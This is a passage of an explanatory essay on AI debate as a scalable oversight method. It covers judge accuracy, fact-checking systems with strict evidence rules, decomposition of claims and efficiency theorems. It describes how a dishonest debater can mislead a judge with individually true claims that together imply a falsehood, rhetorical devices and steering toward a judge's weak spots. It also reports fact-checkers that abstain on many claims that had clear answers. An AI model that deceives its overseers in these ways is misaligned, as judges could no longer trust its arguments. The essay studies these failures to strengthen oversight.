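These accuracy figures count only final answers, and a judge can reach the right one without noticing a flaw in the step that joins the passages. With two answers to choose from, a judge who worked out 68% of the cases and guessed the rest would be right 84% of the time, the same as the judges of the human debates in 2023. A judge might also favour the right side because its quotations seemed more relevant, without seeing the flaw in the other side's reasoning. Under one judge prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the debater who solved a mathematics problem wins if the original final answer is correct, so a solution with an invalid step can still win.

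Liu and colleagues asked their judges afterwards what they had noticed. Only 30% correctly identified the side that had used a rhetorical device, and 11% identified the device. Judges who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. Noticing the manipulation seems to have helped judges resist it. The figures combine all four devices, so they do not show how often judges spotted a fallacy.

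When judges cannot see the text, the advantage of debate could also come largely from finding evidence. Khan and colleagues gave model judges only the quotations from their debates, only the arguments, or both. Judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. This supports the idea that a judge can put passages together, since nobody had written out the steps joining them. But adding the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer, which counts against the idea that judges benefit from reading those steps.

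Judging how quotations fit together, once the relevant ones are on the page, resembles a task in which the judge can see all the information. Kenton and colleagues found that on such tasks, including mathematics and logic, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem and another criticised it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, reducing the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed by 7 to 10 percentage points.

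Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to two conditions: the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections. In the two pairings that showed no benefit, judges tended to take objections on the critic's word and checked less after hearing from a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the finding is a problem for any scheme that relies on an opponent to make the judge more careful.

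Two of the studies with hidden stories classify wrong verdicts by cause. A verdict could have several causes, so the percentages below do not add up to 100.

| Cause of a wrong verdict after a debate | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The side with the right answer used evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| The judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| That side did not answer its opponent properly | 21% | 26% |
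| The right answer was hard to show by quotation | No such category | 26% |
| The right answer required large inferences | 4% | 14% |
| The judge made an invalid leap of logic | No such category | 2% |

The last row covers only leaps that the judge made, so it doesn't show that joining steps almost never mislead judges. Cases where a judge accepted a debater's bad step could fall under several other headings. Khan and colleagues explain that the side with the right answer often failed to quote a passage that would clearly have disproved its opponent's claim. If that claim combined genuine quotations wrongly, the case would appear in the table as poor use of evidence. The percentages for the human debates are also based on only about 25 wrong verdicts.

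Neither classification has a category for accepting genuine quotations that do not together support the conclusion. The experiments also do not report accuracy separately for questions that need several passages. Michael and colleagues' selection rule comes closest, but a question that needs more than two sentences of context may need only one longer passage.

### What the judge and the opponent need

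The argument must be short enough for the judge to consider as a whole. In the human debates of 2023, the debaters revealed on average 3.5% of a story, about 1,000 characters. The argument about Mira would easily fit within that length. An argument from hundreds of passages would not, unless the debaters first narrowed their disagreement to one small part, as the original proposal for debate intended.

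Some long arguments are easy to attack. An opponent can refute the claim that every Acme plant passed inspection by quoting the report that the Nantes plant failed. Causal claims are harder to attack, because a rival explanation, such as an industry-wide fall in sales, weakens the claim without refuting it. The judge then has to weigh the two explanations, and further quotations may make that harder.

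The judge must also be able to follow the missing step, because even if an opponent quotes a missing fact, the judge still has to understand why it matters. Judges can avoid some errors by withholding a verdict when they are unsure. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. Combining the verdicts of six people raised accuracy to as much as 98%. But in the human debates of 2023, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

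Finally, the opponent needs the missing passage and a chance to quote it. In the experiments with hidden texts, both debaters had the whole text, including any passage that could settle the question, but they often failed to use that passage. An opponent searching the web or a company's archives may never find the passage, and in a complicated argument it may not be able to find the flaw.

The rules of a debate can also prevent an opponent from using a passage they have found. Liu and colleagues did not allow new evidence in the final speeches, so a debater who noticed a bad inference late could only reinterpret facts already in the debate. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round.

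Letting one side speak last may bias the judge towards that side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that a model judge favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns, although their questions had no correct answers. More rounds do not reliably help either. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, but an average over many questions could hide the few in which a late quotation would have changed the verdict.

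If the documents about Mira include her birthplace but not the line about the inn, extra rounds cannot help, because the opponent has nothing to quote that shows which Alder the birth record refers to.

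## The view that a claim should go no further than a single passage

When no document shows which Alder the birth record means, neither the judge nor an opponent can test the step from Alder to France. A stricter scheme rules out that step by accepting a claim only if one passage states it. The system may report that Mira was born in Alder, but it may report that the founder of Acme was born in France only if it finds a document that states this outright.

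Under this view, every accepted claim is a verified leaf, so it is true as long as the sources are right. The earlier argument from 20 leaves guaranteed only 42% reliability for its conclusion, while a system that reported the leaves without drawing a conclusion could guarantee 99% reliability for each one.

In return, the rule loses every conclusion that needs joint support. It also leaves somebody else to combine the evidence. A biographer who writes "The founder of Acme was born in France" may have read the same birth record and looked up the wrong Alder. The sentence then passes as a leaf, and the mistake counts as an error in the source. Relying on the biographer can still be an improvement, because the biographer saw the whole record and may know the village, but the risk of a mistake remains and now depends on whether the source is right.

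### Wikipedia's rule against synthesis

Wikipedia's no original research policy, as worded in April 2024, bars editors from combining sources to reach or imply a conclusion that none of the sources states. If one source supports A and another supports B, an editor may write "A and B, therefore C" only if a reliable source has already published that argument about the article's subject. The ban also covers combining two parts of a single source that the source itself does not connect.

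The policy's example is a pair of sentences about the United Nations. The first gives the organisation's aim of maintaining peace and continues "but since its creation there have been 160 wars throughout the world". The second joins the same two facts with "and" and puts "only" before the number. The first suggests that the UN has failed, and the second that it has done rather well. These opposite conclusions come entirely from the words "but", "and" and "only", so a program that checked each half against a passage would accept both sentences.

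A strict rule therefore has to cover what a text implies as well as what it states. If a system lists only the three leaves of the Acme argument, the reader in the Scottish case still comes away believing something false. Wikipedia's rule forbids this, but an editor has to notice the implication. A checker that reviews each written claim would miss it, because the fourth claim isn't in the text.

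Implications can be hard to spot. The policy describes a real dispute in which one author, called Smith, accused another, called Jones, of plagiarism for copying references out of someone else's book. Editors could report the accusation and Jones's reply. They could not add a paragraph noting that a Harvard writing manual requires authors to cite the source they actually consulted, but does not call a breach of this rule plagiarism. The paragraph's only purpose was to clear Jones, although no sentence in it did so explicitly. To include it, an editor would need a reliable source that had applied the manual to this dispute.

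The policy's two main reasons are that readers must be able to verify an article's content in a published source and that editors should not use articles to advance their own views. The second reason is stronger for an AI system that argues for one side, because the system chooses both the passages and the words between them. The rule also makes claims easier to check. When editors use original documents, such as diaries or census results, they may write only what any educated reader could confirm without specialist knowledge.

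The exceptions allow editors to translate, paraphrase, and read a figure off a chart. Editors may also do routine calculations, such as adding numbers, converting units or working out a person's age, if they agree that the result is correct and reflects the sources fairly. They should not compare statistics from sources that used different methods.

These exceptions are sensible, but some of them are joining steps, like the sum of Acme's engineers and managers. Calculating someone's age at an event requires their date of birth and the date of the event, and if these come from two documents, both must be about the same person. Wikipedia asks editors to agree on the result, so people still check the step. An automated scheme that copied the exceptions without the editors would again allow unchecked steps.

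### Two fact-checkers with strict rules

Both fact-checking systems that Pavlíček and his coauthors described in November 2026 limit how far a verdict may go beyond the quoted text. In the first, a judge model reads a claim and up to eight passages, rates how each passage bears on the claim, and returns a verdict. Code then keeps a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge rated at least one passage as agreeing with that verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise, the code changes the verdict to "not enough information". The claim about the founder of Acme would fail this test if the judge rated its three passages correctly.

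Pavlíček and colleagues tested the system on 293 claims from three public collections: FEVER, its successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, which contains real claims that fact-checkers have investigated. With small stores of evidence, which made the right passage easy to find, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. For 33 of these, the judge had received all the evidence the annotators relied on.

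| Reason for the answer "not enough information" | Claims |
|---|---|
| The judge itself abstained | 15 |
| Code overrode a verdict that contradicted the judge's own reasoning | 5 |
| Code overrode a correct verdict because no passage had a matching rating | 3 |
| A check on who said what withheld the verdict | 8 |
| The judge declared a conflict without evidence on both sides | 2 |

The demand for a single passage caused only two of the 18 overrides. In both cases, two passages jointly supported the claim. The judge reached the right verdict and rated each passage as partial support, but the verdict was overridden because neither passage was enough alone. The third claim in that row failed because the judge returned no ratings. The most common cause of overrides was the check on who said what, which ran whenever a claim contained a word from a list of reporting verbs. The noun "states" triggered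 it in a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states".

The judge's own 15 abstentions suggest a broader tendency not to infer. Pavlíček and his coauthors sorted them with Claude's help and treat the categories as exploratory. In four cases, the judge did not take an arithmetic or evaluative step, such as dividing one stated count by another to check a percentage. In five others, it did not draw a conclusion from a description that the annotators considered incompatible with the claim. For example, when a film was described as science fiction, the judge did not rule out that it was a horror film. That was reasonable, since a film can be both.

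Across all 293 claims, the rule requiring a matching passage overrode nine verdicts, three of them right and six wrong. In five of the wrong ones, the judge had reasoned that the claim was false but then entered "supported" in the verdict field. The study counts these five as neutral because the replacement label, "not enough information", was also wrong. For soundness they are a clear gain, since the rule stopped the system from endorsing five false claims. However, the errors it caught were clerical, and none of the five involved wrongly combined passages.

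The rule also does not ensure that one passage is sufficient, because it relies on the judge's own ratings. Pavlíček and colleagues still defend such rules, arguing that readers can do little with a verdict that nobody can trace to a passage, no matter how often such verdicts are right. They want developers to measure how many correct verdicts the rules remove.

In the second system, two models propose quotations, and an auditor must decide what each quotation establishes and name the kind of inference involved. Code accepts only direct and numerical inferences, and rejects indirect ones and arguments from a lack of support. This rule restricts the kind of inference but not the number of passages, since a single finding may contain several quotations.

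Pavlíček and colleagues ran this system on 300 AVeriTeC claims with six different assignments of models to the roles. When it reached a verdict, it was right 77% to 81% of the time. It abstained on 131 to 148 of the claims, although "not enough information" was the correct label for only 45.

Compared with a single judge using the same 9-billion-parameter model and the same evidence, the stricter procedure did better in some ways and worse in others.

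| Procedure | Claims decided | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 203 | 153 | 50 |
| Two proposers and an auditor | 166 | 130 | 36 |

The procedure avoided 14 wrong decisions but gave up 23 right ones. Few of its abstentions came from the code's limits on inference, and most of the strictness came from how the auditor read the quotations. Of the 388 findings proposed with this model, the auditor judged that 129 neither supported nor refuted the claim, while the code blocked only 24 that the auditor had accepted.

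The auditors disagreed about a claim that two named men had received eight-month prison sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but referred to the men only as "the pair". The 9-billion-parameter auditor accepted the claim, as the annotators had. The two larger auditors did not, because nothing in the passage connected the names to the event. The example of the two Alders raised the same problem, but here most readers would assume that the pair were the men named. A rule that each claim needs direct support does not settle whether readers may make that assumption.

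Strict rules also let through passages that had nothing to do with the claim. When the researchers removed the annotated evidence and left only passages written for other claims, the procedure with the 9-billion-parameter model still decided 38 of the 300 claims, including the one about vegans, which it refuted with the name of a prank website. The verdict matched the correct label in 28 of the 38 cases, so some of the passages may have been relevant by chance. But the auditor decides what counts as direct support, and the code cannot detect the auditor's mistakes.

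### What the rule costs

How many claims a single-passage rule loses depends on the material and on how long a passage may be. FEVER (Thorne et al., 2018) reports that about 17% of its claims needed evidence from several sentences together, so a rule that allowed only one sentence would lose them. About 12% needed evidence from more than one page, and these would be lost even if a whole page counted as one passage. The shares are probably higher in research or investigative work, since FEVER's annotators derived their claims from Wikipedia.

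Allowing longer passages permits some claims that shorter ones would rule out, but part of the original problem returns. If a page mentions Mira's birth in Alder in one paragraph and a French city called Alder in another, someone still has to check whether the page connects the two. This is why Wikipedia's rule also applies within a single source.

The rule does the most harm when nobody has yet published the conclusion. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed a connection between two sets of medical articles that did not cite each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, reduces the clumping of platelets, and makes blood vessels less prone to constrict. The other set was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. It reported that patients tended to have viscous blood and platelets that clumped easily.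 Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients. No article in either set had proposed this, so a system that could repeat only what one passage stated could not have suggested it.

The articles did not establish that the treatment would work. Thick blood might accompany the attacks without causing them, or fish oil might change the blood too little to matter. In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a double-blind trial with 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients with the primary form of the condition, which occurs by itself, but not for those with the secondary form, which accompanies another disease. Swanson's hypothesis was worth testing and turned out to be partly right, but a flat statement that fish oil helps people with Raynaud's syndrome would have gone too far.

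Strict rules may also affect how well a system writes about a body of research. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three AI tools the 102 articles behind a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The tools were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user uploads. Each had to write a critical synthesis on ten themes, citing a source and page for every claim and using no outside knowledge. If the articles did not settle a point, the tool had to say so.

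Two experts then rated the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had produced each one. Reviewer A had led the published review, and reviewer B had taken no part in it.

| Tool | Accuracy, reviewer A | Insight, reviewer A | Accuracy, reviewer B | Insight, reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

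Both reviewers rated every text higher for accuracy than for insight, though reviewer A's two scores for Claude Code were nearly equal. Reviewer B called the outputs "fine, but quite uninsightful". Al Kalbani and colleagues attribute this partly to the tools and partly to their own instructions, which penalised unsupported statements but did not reward well-founded interpretations, so the tools wrote cautiously.

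That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The researchers ran each tool only once and tested only one version of the instructions, with no looser version for comparison. The instructions also allowed inferences across articles as long as the tool labelled them, so they were milder than a true single-passage rule.

The rules did not prevent all overstatement either. The instructions forbade the tools to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, but all three wrote about agreement with more confidence than the articles justified, and one claimed "absolute consensus". Another error came from the literature itself. One text described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do, but the original 1968 definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. Each of those later articles would support the mistaken sentence, and a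 reader can find the mistake only by comparing them with the 1968 definition. A rule against combining passages would also prevent a system from reporting the results of such a comparison.

### Offering the conclusion as an inference

Defenders of the rule can reply that it does not have to suppress any of these conclusions. The system can state what the passages establish and give the conclusion separately, labelled as its own inference. Swanson's idea would appear as a hypothesis, with the findings about fish oil and about Raynaud's syndrome quoted underneath. Wikipedia does not allow its editors to do this, but an AI system that reports to a judge has no reason to follow an encyclopedia's policy on original ideas.

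The literature-review test partly supports this reply. The last of the ten themes was what research was still missing, which is hard to answer with quotations alone because articles rarely list what the rest of the literature lacks. NotebookLM repeated four gaps that it attributed to the articles. Codex presented its gaps as inferences from comparing the articles, and Claude Code separated the gaps that authors had stated from those it had inferred. The inferred gaps were close to the published review's recommendations, including a clear definition of the plume and calculations of where its air comes from. Reviewer A rated Claude Code's answer highest on this theme, while reviewer B rated the three about equally.

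Labels work only if the system applies them correctly and the reader understands them. The instructions in that test required every statement to carry one of three labels: direct finding, author interpretation or cross-article inference. They did not define the labels, and both reviewers found them unclear. Presenting an inference as a direct finding can also help a system persuade the judge, so somebody has to check each label against the passages.

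A label is more useful if it names the assumption behind the inference. A judge who reads "Inference: the founder of Acme was born in France, assuming that the birth record means the French Alder" knows which fact to look for. Without the assumption, the label is only a general warning. In the Scottish case, both versions of the label would be accurate and the conclusion would still be false. A judge who needs to know where she was born must leave the question open or find out which Alder the record means.

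## The view that every joining step must be checked as a claim of its own

When a conclusion is labelled as an inference, the judge knows that no passage states it outright, but still has to work out whether it follows from the passages. A more demanding scheme requires the system to defend the inference. To conclude that the founder of Acme was born in France, the system must also assert that the birth record and the gazetteer refer to the same Alder. An opponent can challenge that assertion and a judge can reject it, just like a claim about Mira's birthplace.

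The scheme is a form of decomposition, which means breaking a claim into smaller claims that are meant to settle it together. Unlike the single-passage rule, it allows conclusions that need support from several passages together, but somebody has to write down what each joining step assumes.

### The Acme argument as a tree

Written out in full, the conclusion "The founder of Acme was born in France" rests on five statements, and the first of these rests on four more:

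1. The founder of Acme was born in Alder.
   - Mira founded Acme. (Quotation)
   - Mira was born in Alder. (Quotation)
   - Both passages mean the same Mira.
   - These three statements establish statement 1.
2. Alder is a city in France. (Quotation)
3. The birth record and the gazetteer mean the same Alder.
4. Alder was already in France when Mira was born.
5. Statements 1 to 4 establish the conclusion.

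A string match can help check only three of the nine lines. In the Scottish case, those three lines pass, and the opponent disputes statement 3. The system must support that statement with further claims, for example that both documents place Alder on the same river. The opponent can quote the line about the only inn in this part of Scotland. The judge then has to decide only whether the two documents refer to the same place, not who founded Acme.

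If neither side can find a passage showing which Alder the record refers to, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. A rule that the system must support every statement keeps the judge from accepting a false conclusion in the Scottish case, but it also makes the judge reject a true one in the French case. Writing statement 3 down makes the judge's decision depend on the right question, which Alder the record refers to, but it adds no evidence, so the three quotations still fit both cases equally well.

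Statement 5 differs from statements 3 and 4 because it is about the inference, not the world. Adding more statements like it would start Carroll's regress, so at some point the judge has to see that the conclusion follows. But the opponent still needs to be able to attack statement 5, in case the author forgot something. Suppose the author left out statement 4, and Alder was part of Germany when Mira was born. Statements 1 to 3 would all be true, and the only false claim left in the top level of the tree would be that they establish the conclusion.

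### From a long argument to one small statement

A judge can check every line of a nine-line argument. But an argument that joins 1,024 leaves two at a time also has 1,023 joining steps, and no judge will read them all. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the original proposal for debate, described how two competing systems could reduce such an argument to a single ruling.

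One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose that Alice, one of the debaters, claims there are 169. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice must also say how many primes lie below 500. She gives the true figure, 95, which commits her to 74 primes between 500 and 1,000.
2. Bob, the other debater, knows that the upper half contains only 73 and disputes that half.
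3. Alice must split the upper half at 750 and give a count for each part. The two counts have to add up to 74, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks it.
4. After about ten rounds the disputed range contains a single number, which Alice has miscounted. The judge checks whether that number is prime.

The judge does some addition along the way and tests one number, although the original claim was about a thousand. The same method works for a long chain of reasoning if Alice states what the first half establishes and Bob chooses which half to dispute. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge with modest computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an enormous amount of time.

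A judge can learn something about the whole tree of possible arguments from a debate that follows only one path through it. Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments at OpenAI, explained why in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. One debater knows the tree, and the other searches it for a flaw. If the search ends at a statement that is sound, the judge can be confident that the rest of the tree is sound too. She added that this holds only if the opponent raises the relevant criticisms.

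Ruling only once also changes how the judge's own mistakes add up. Suppose a judge gets 2% of small statements wrong. If nobody can predict which ones, the risk from these mistakes is 2% for the whole debate, however long the argument is. But a dishonest opponent who knows the judge's weak spots could steer the debate to a statement the judge would get wrong and defeat a true conclusion. In an argument with 39 leaves and joining steps, like the one used earlier to illustrate the error bound, the chance that there is at least one such statement is 1 − 0.98³⁹, or about 55%, if the mistakes are independent.

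### Why the opponent must be able to dispute the step itself

If a count of primes is wrong, the count for at least one of the halves must also be wrong, because the total is the sum of the two. But a conclusion drawn from documents can be false even when every passage it combines is true, as with the three passages in the Scottish case. If the rules let the opponent dispute only the parts, it has to dispute one of three true statements, and it loses.

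When Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could make claims that were each correct but together suggested something false (*Debate update*, 2020). The honest debater had to pick one of the claims to continue with, and so could never address the suggestion. They therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given the claims made in that round. An honest debater who accepts every claim can then dispute the conclusion they suggest together.

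If opponents can dispute a joining step, one who knows where the problem lies always has a good move. As the derivation of the error bound showed, a false conclusion can always be traced to a false leaf or a bad joining step. At each false statement, the opponent moves down to a false part if there is one and otherwise disputes the step. Without the option to dispute the step, the opponent can get stuck at a false statement whose parts are all true.

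A dispute about a joining step has to end in an inference that the judge can assess. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree on three statements:

- The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
- Forgetful functors are unique.
- Left adjoints are unique.

Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that this conclusion follows from the three statements and rule against her. She can't switch to rejecting one of the statements, because she opened the debate by saying exactly where the first mistake was.

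Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw. The Acme argument shows how one might. "Mira was born in Alder, Alder is in France, so Mira was born in France" has the same reassuring form. A judge who checks only the form will accept it unless an opponent points out that there are two Alders.

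### Debates with an efficiency guarantee

The 2018 theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed "doubly efficient" debates, in which the honest side does little more work than it would take to solve the problem, and the judge does far less.

They treat the task as a program that runs for some number of steps, *T*. Most steps are mechanical, but some put a question to human judgement. The simplest version works like this:

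1. The first debater runs the program and writes down the result of every step.
2. The second debater runs it too and points to one step that the first got wrong, along with the earlier results that the step used.
3. The judge reads only those results and redoes that one step, asking a person if the step calls for human judgement.
4. The first debater wins if its entry was right, and the second wins if it was wrong.

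The proof is short. If the first debater's final answer is wrong, at least one entry in its record does not follow from the results it depends on, and the second debater can find that entry by running the program. If the first debater was honest, every entry follows, so the second debater has no error to find. The number of questions people must answer stays the same however long the program runs, and the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*.

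People do not always agree, so a second version uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to combine existing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The first debater leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find such a flaw in it. If the second debater objects, human raters examine the study, and the first debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

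This version needs the final answer to be stable, meaning that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most *K* times that amount. *K* can be as large as the number of steps in the program, much as small errors add up in a long argument, and the method then saves nothing.

Even when *K* is small, the guaranteed number of human judgements is far from practical. The published protocol has the judge collect 192 × (150*K*)² × ln 100 of them for the disputed step. For *K* = 1 that comes to about 20 million, because the judge must detect a discrepancy of one part in 600. The number does not grow with the length of the argument, which is what the theorem was meant to show, and other versions of the proof may need fewer. (The version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer has different constants.)

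### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues measured the judge's work more directly, by counting the bits of the debate and the input that the judge must read. Their basic construction uses a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her record or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob named, then that gate's output and two inputs.

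Naming one of *s* gates takes log₂ *s* bits, so the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. The paper's main theorem extends the result to every problem that a debate of manageable length can settle, and the number of bits still grows only with the logarithm of the input's size.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an input of a million bits, for which they say around 20 queries are enough, however complex the problem. That is a little optimistic, because about 20 is the minimum for any problem that depends on the whole input, and their formula gives 43 for a circuit with a trillion gates. Both figures are tiny, but most of these queries only read which gate Bob chose, so they should not be counted as 20 separate human judgements about an argument.

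Two debaters may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026) describes protocols in which a single system convinces the judge, again for programs that can consult an outside source such as human judgement.

### Joining steps with and without a program

The input bits of a circuit are the leaves, and the gates are the joining steps. An AND gate outputs 1 exactly when both of its inputs are 1, so the judge can check any AND gate against a four-row table. Everyone knows the rule in advance, and it depends on no assumptions outside the table. The judge can also check each joining step in the 2023 protocols, because it is either one step of a known program or a question that a person can answer.

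An argument in ordinary prose has no such program behind it. One could write a program for the Acme question:

1. Find the founder's name.
2. Find the birthplace in the birth record.
3. Look the place up in the gazetteer.
4. Report the country.

In the Scottish case, an honest debater who runs this program gets "France". The opponent runs it too and finds no mistake, so the judge accepts a false conclusion. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the instructions were carried out correctly, and the error here is in the instructions themselves.

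To fix the program, its author has to add an instruction to ask whether both documents refer to the same place. The guarantee then covers that question too, but it guarantees only that the result matches what people would answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in the 2023 paper that their theorems apply to reasoning a person could have checked by reading the whole record. They leave open what happens when people would answer some of the questions wrongly.

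They also allow the first debater to propose the plan itself and justify it. In the caffeine example, the system would devise its own method for reviewing the studies and argue that it is sound. The program then starts by checking that each step of the plan is clearly correct. This brings the choice of method into the debate, but the check again depends on human judgement, with no table to look up.

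The 2026 paper has a similar gap. Its proofs assume unlimited debaters and a circuit that all parties know. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems what happens when the debaters are limited, when the judge's workings are opaque, as with a language model, and when the questions are about human values.

### Four assumptions about splitting a claim

To carry the guarantee over to arguments in prose, four things would have to be true:

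1. Somebody can break the claim into parts that are small enough to judge.
2. The judge can assess each part without seeing the others or the rest of the source.
3. The parts settle the whole, so that the conclusion is true if all of them are.
4. An honest debater knows which part is wrong when the conclusion is false.

The first assumption doesn't hold for some knowledge, because it wasn't acquired through explicit steps. Barnes's example is a model that relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout its training data. A judge could check the rule only by going back through that data, which is impractical to do every time the question comes up.

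The third assumption is doubtful when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Ten facts might each be weak evidence that Acme's price rise reduced its sales. If an opponent disputes one of them, the judge sees only that one and can't tell how strongly the other nine support the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any aspect of the summary. They note that this works perfectly if the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether it works in general. They also suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it claimed too much confidence in it.

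### Ought's experiment with movie reviews

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested several of these assumptions early on, using only human participants. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an expert read a movie review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert built a small tree of subclaims supporting the claim, with quotations supporting each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

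Each judge saw a single step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and judged how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, so the joining step was judged separately. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. They collected 1,552 judgements of single steps from 49 trees of about four steps each, and compared these with 1,170 judgements based on the claim alone or on the claim and a few quotations.

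| What the judges assessed | True claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that were true | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| Separate steps with subclaims and quotations | 42% | 91% | 69% |

The experiment does not show that the subclaims helped. Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data, and the last row's accuracy fell to 59% and 55% with two other cut-offs. The difference between the last two rows may be due to chance, and some of the judges who saw subclaims also had more text on which to base their judgments.

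Ought closely examined the mistakes at one cut-off, where the procedure accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges had overlooked that part of a claim had no evidence behind it. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's political statements about Chinese history, stressed its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer actually welcomed the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims never connected the excitement to the politics, and the judges supplied the connection themselves.

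The judges of that step were asked only whether the subclaims supported the claim, so giving the joining step its own judge was not enough. The second expert could not point out the problem either, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review stated the flaw. Ought proposed letting the opponent make claims as well, which is close to the remedy Barnes and Christiano adopted later that year.

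Other mistakes came from judging parts out of context. To support a claim that a film was about high-school activists, an expert quoted the reviewer's phrases "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate. Anyone who read the whole review would know this, but the clues were scattered and would not fit into the 200 characters a reply allowed.

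Splitting also failed for some true claims. Six of the twelve that the procedure rejected had ambiguous or indirect evidence. For example, a critic may show that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without using the word, and no short quotation conveys the overall effect. Ought hoped that larger trees would help. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve rejections, so not all of the failures were due to the method. But the experts also chose claims that suited trees of this size, and claims chosen by someone else might have been harder to split.

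### Splitting rumours into sub-claims

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested splitting on real claims, with a language model as the judge. A model split 399 complicated rumours posted on Twitter during five news events into 1,169 sub-claims, which people then reviewed. Annotators marked each sub-claim true, false or unverified and highlighted the sentences in news articles that justified the verdict.

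Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false. The researchers left out rumours that remained unverified. They varied whether the model saw sub-claims, whether it saw the annotators' verdicts on them, and whether each sub-claim came with its own highlighted sentences or with all the evidence for the rumour. Each score is the average of the model's F1 scores for true rumours and for false rumours. F1 combines the share of rumours in a group that the model identifies with how often it is right when it gives that verdict, and a perfect score is 1.

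| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Splitting a claim clearly helped only when the model received both the correct verdicts and the matching evidence, and in practice nobody has either in advance. When the model received each sub-claim's evidence without the verdicts, its score was the lowest in the table, lower than when the claim was not split at all. This may be because the highlighted sentences had lost the context that made them clear, as in Ought's example of the activists, but the experiment did not test this.

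When the researchers replaced the correct verdicts with Qwen3-14B's own, the score was 0.596 with matching evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. These runs used fewer test cases, so they are only roughly comparable with the table. Two other collections of claims had no annotated sub-claims, so on those the researchers could test only splitting with repeated evidence and no verdicts. The score fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on one and from 0.737 to 0.725 on the other, though the second drop could be due to chance.

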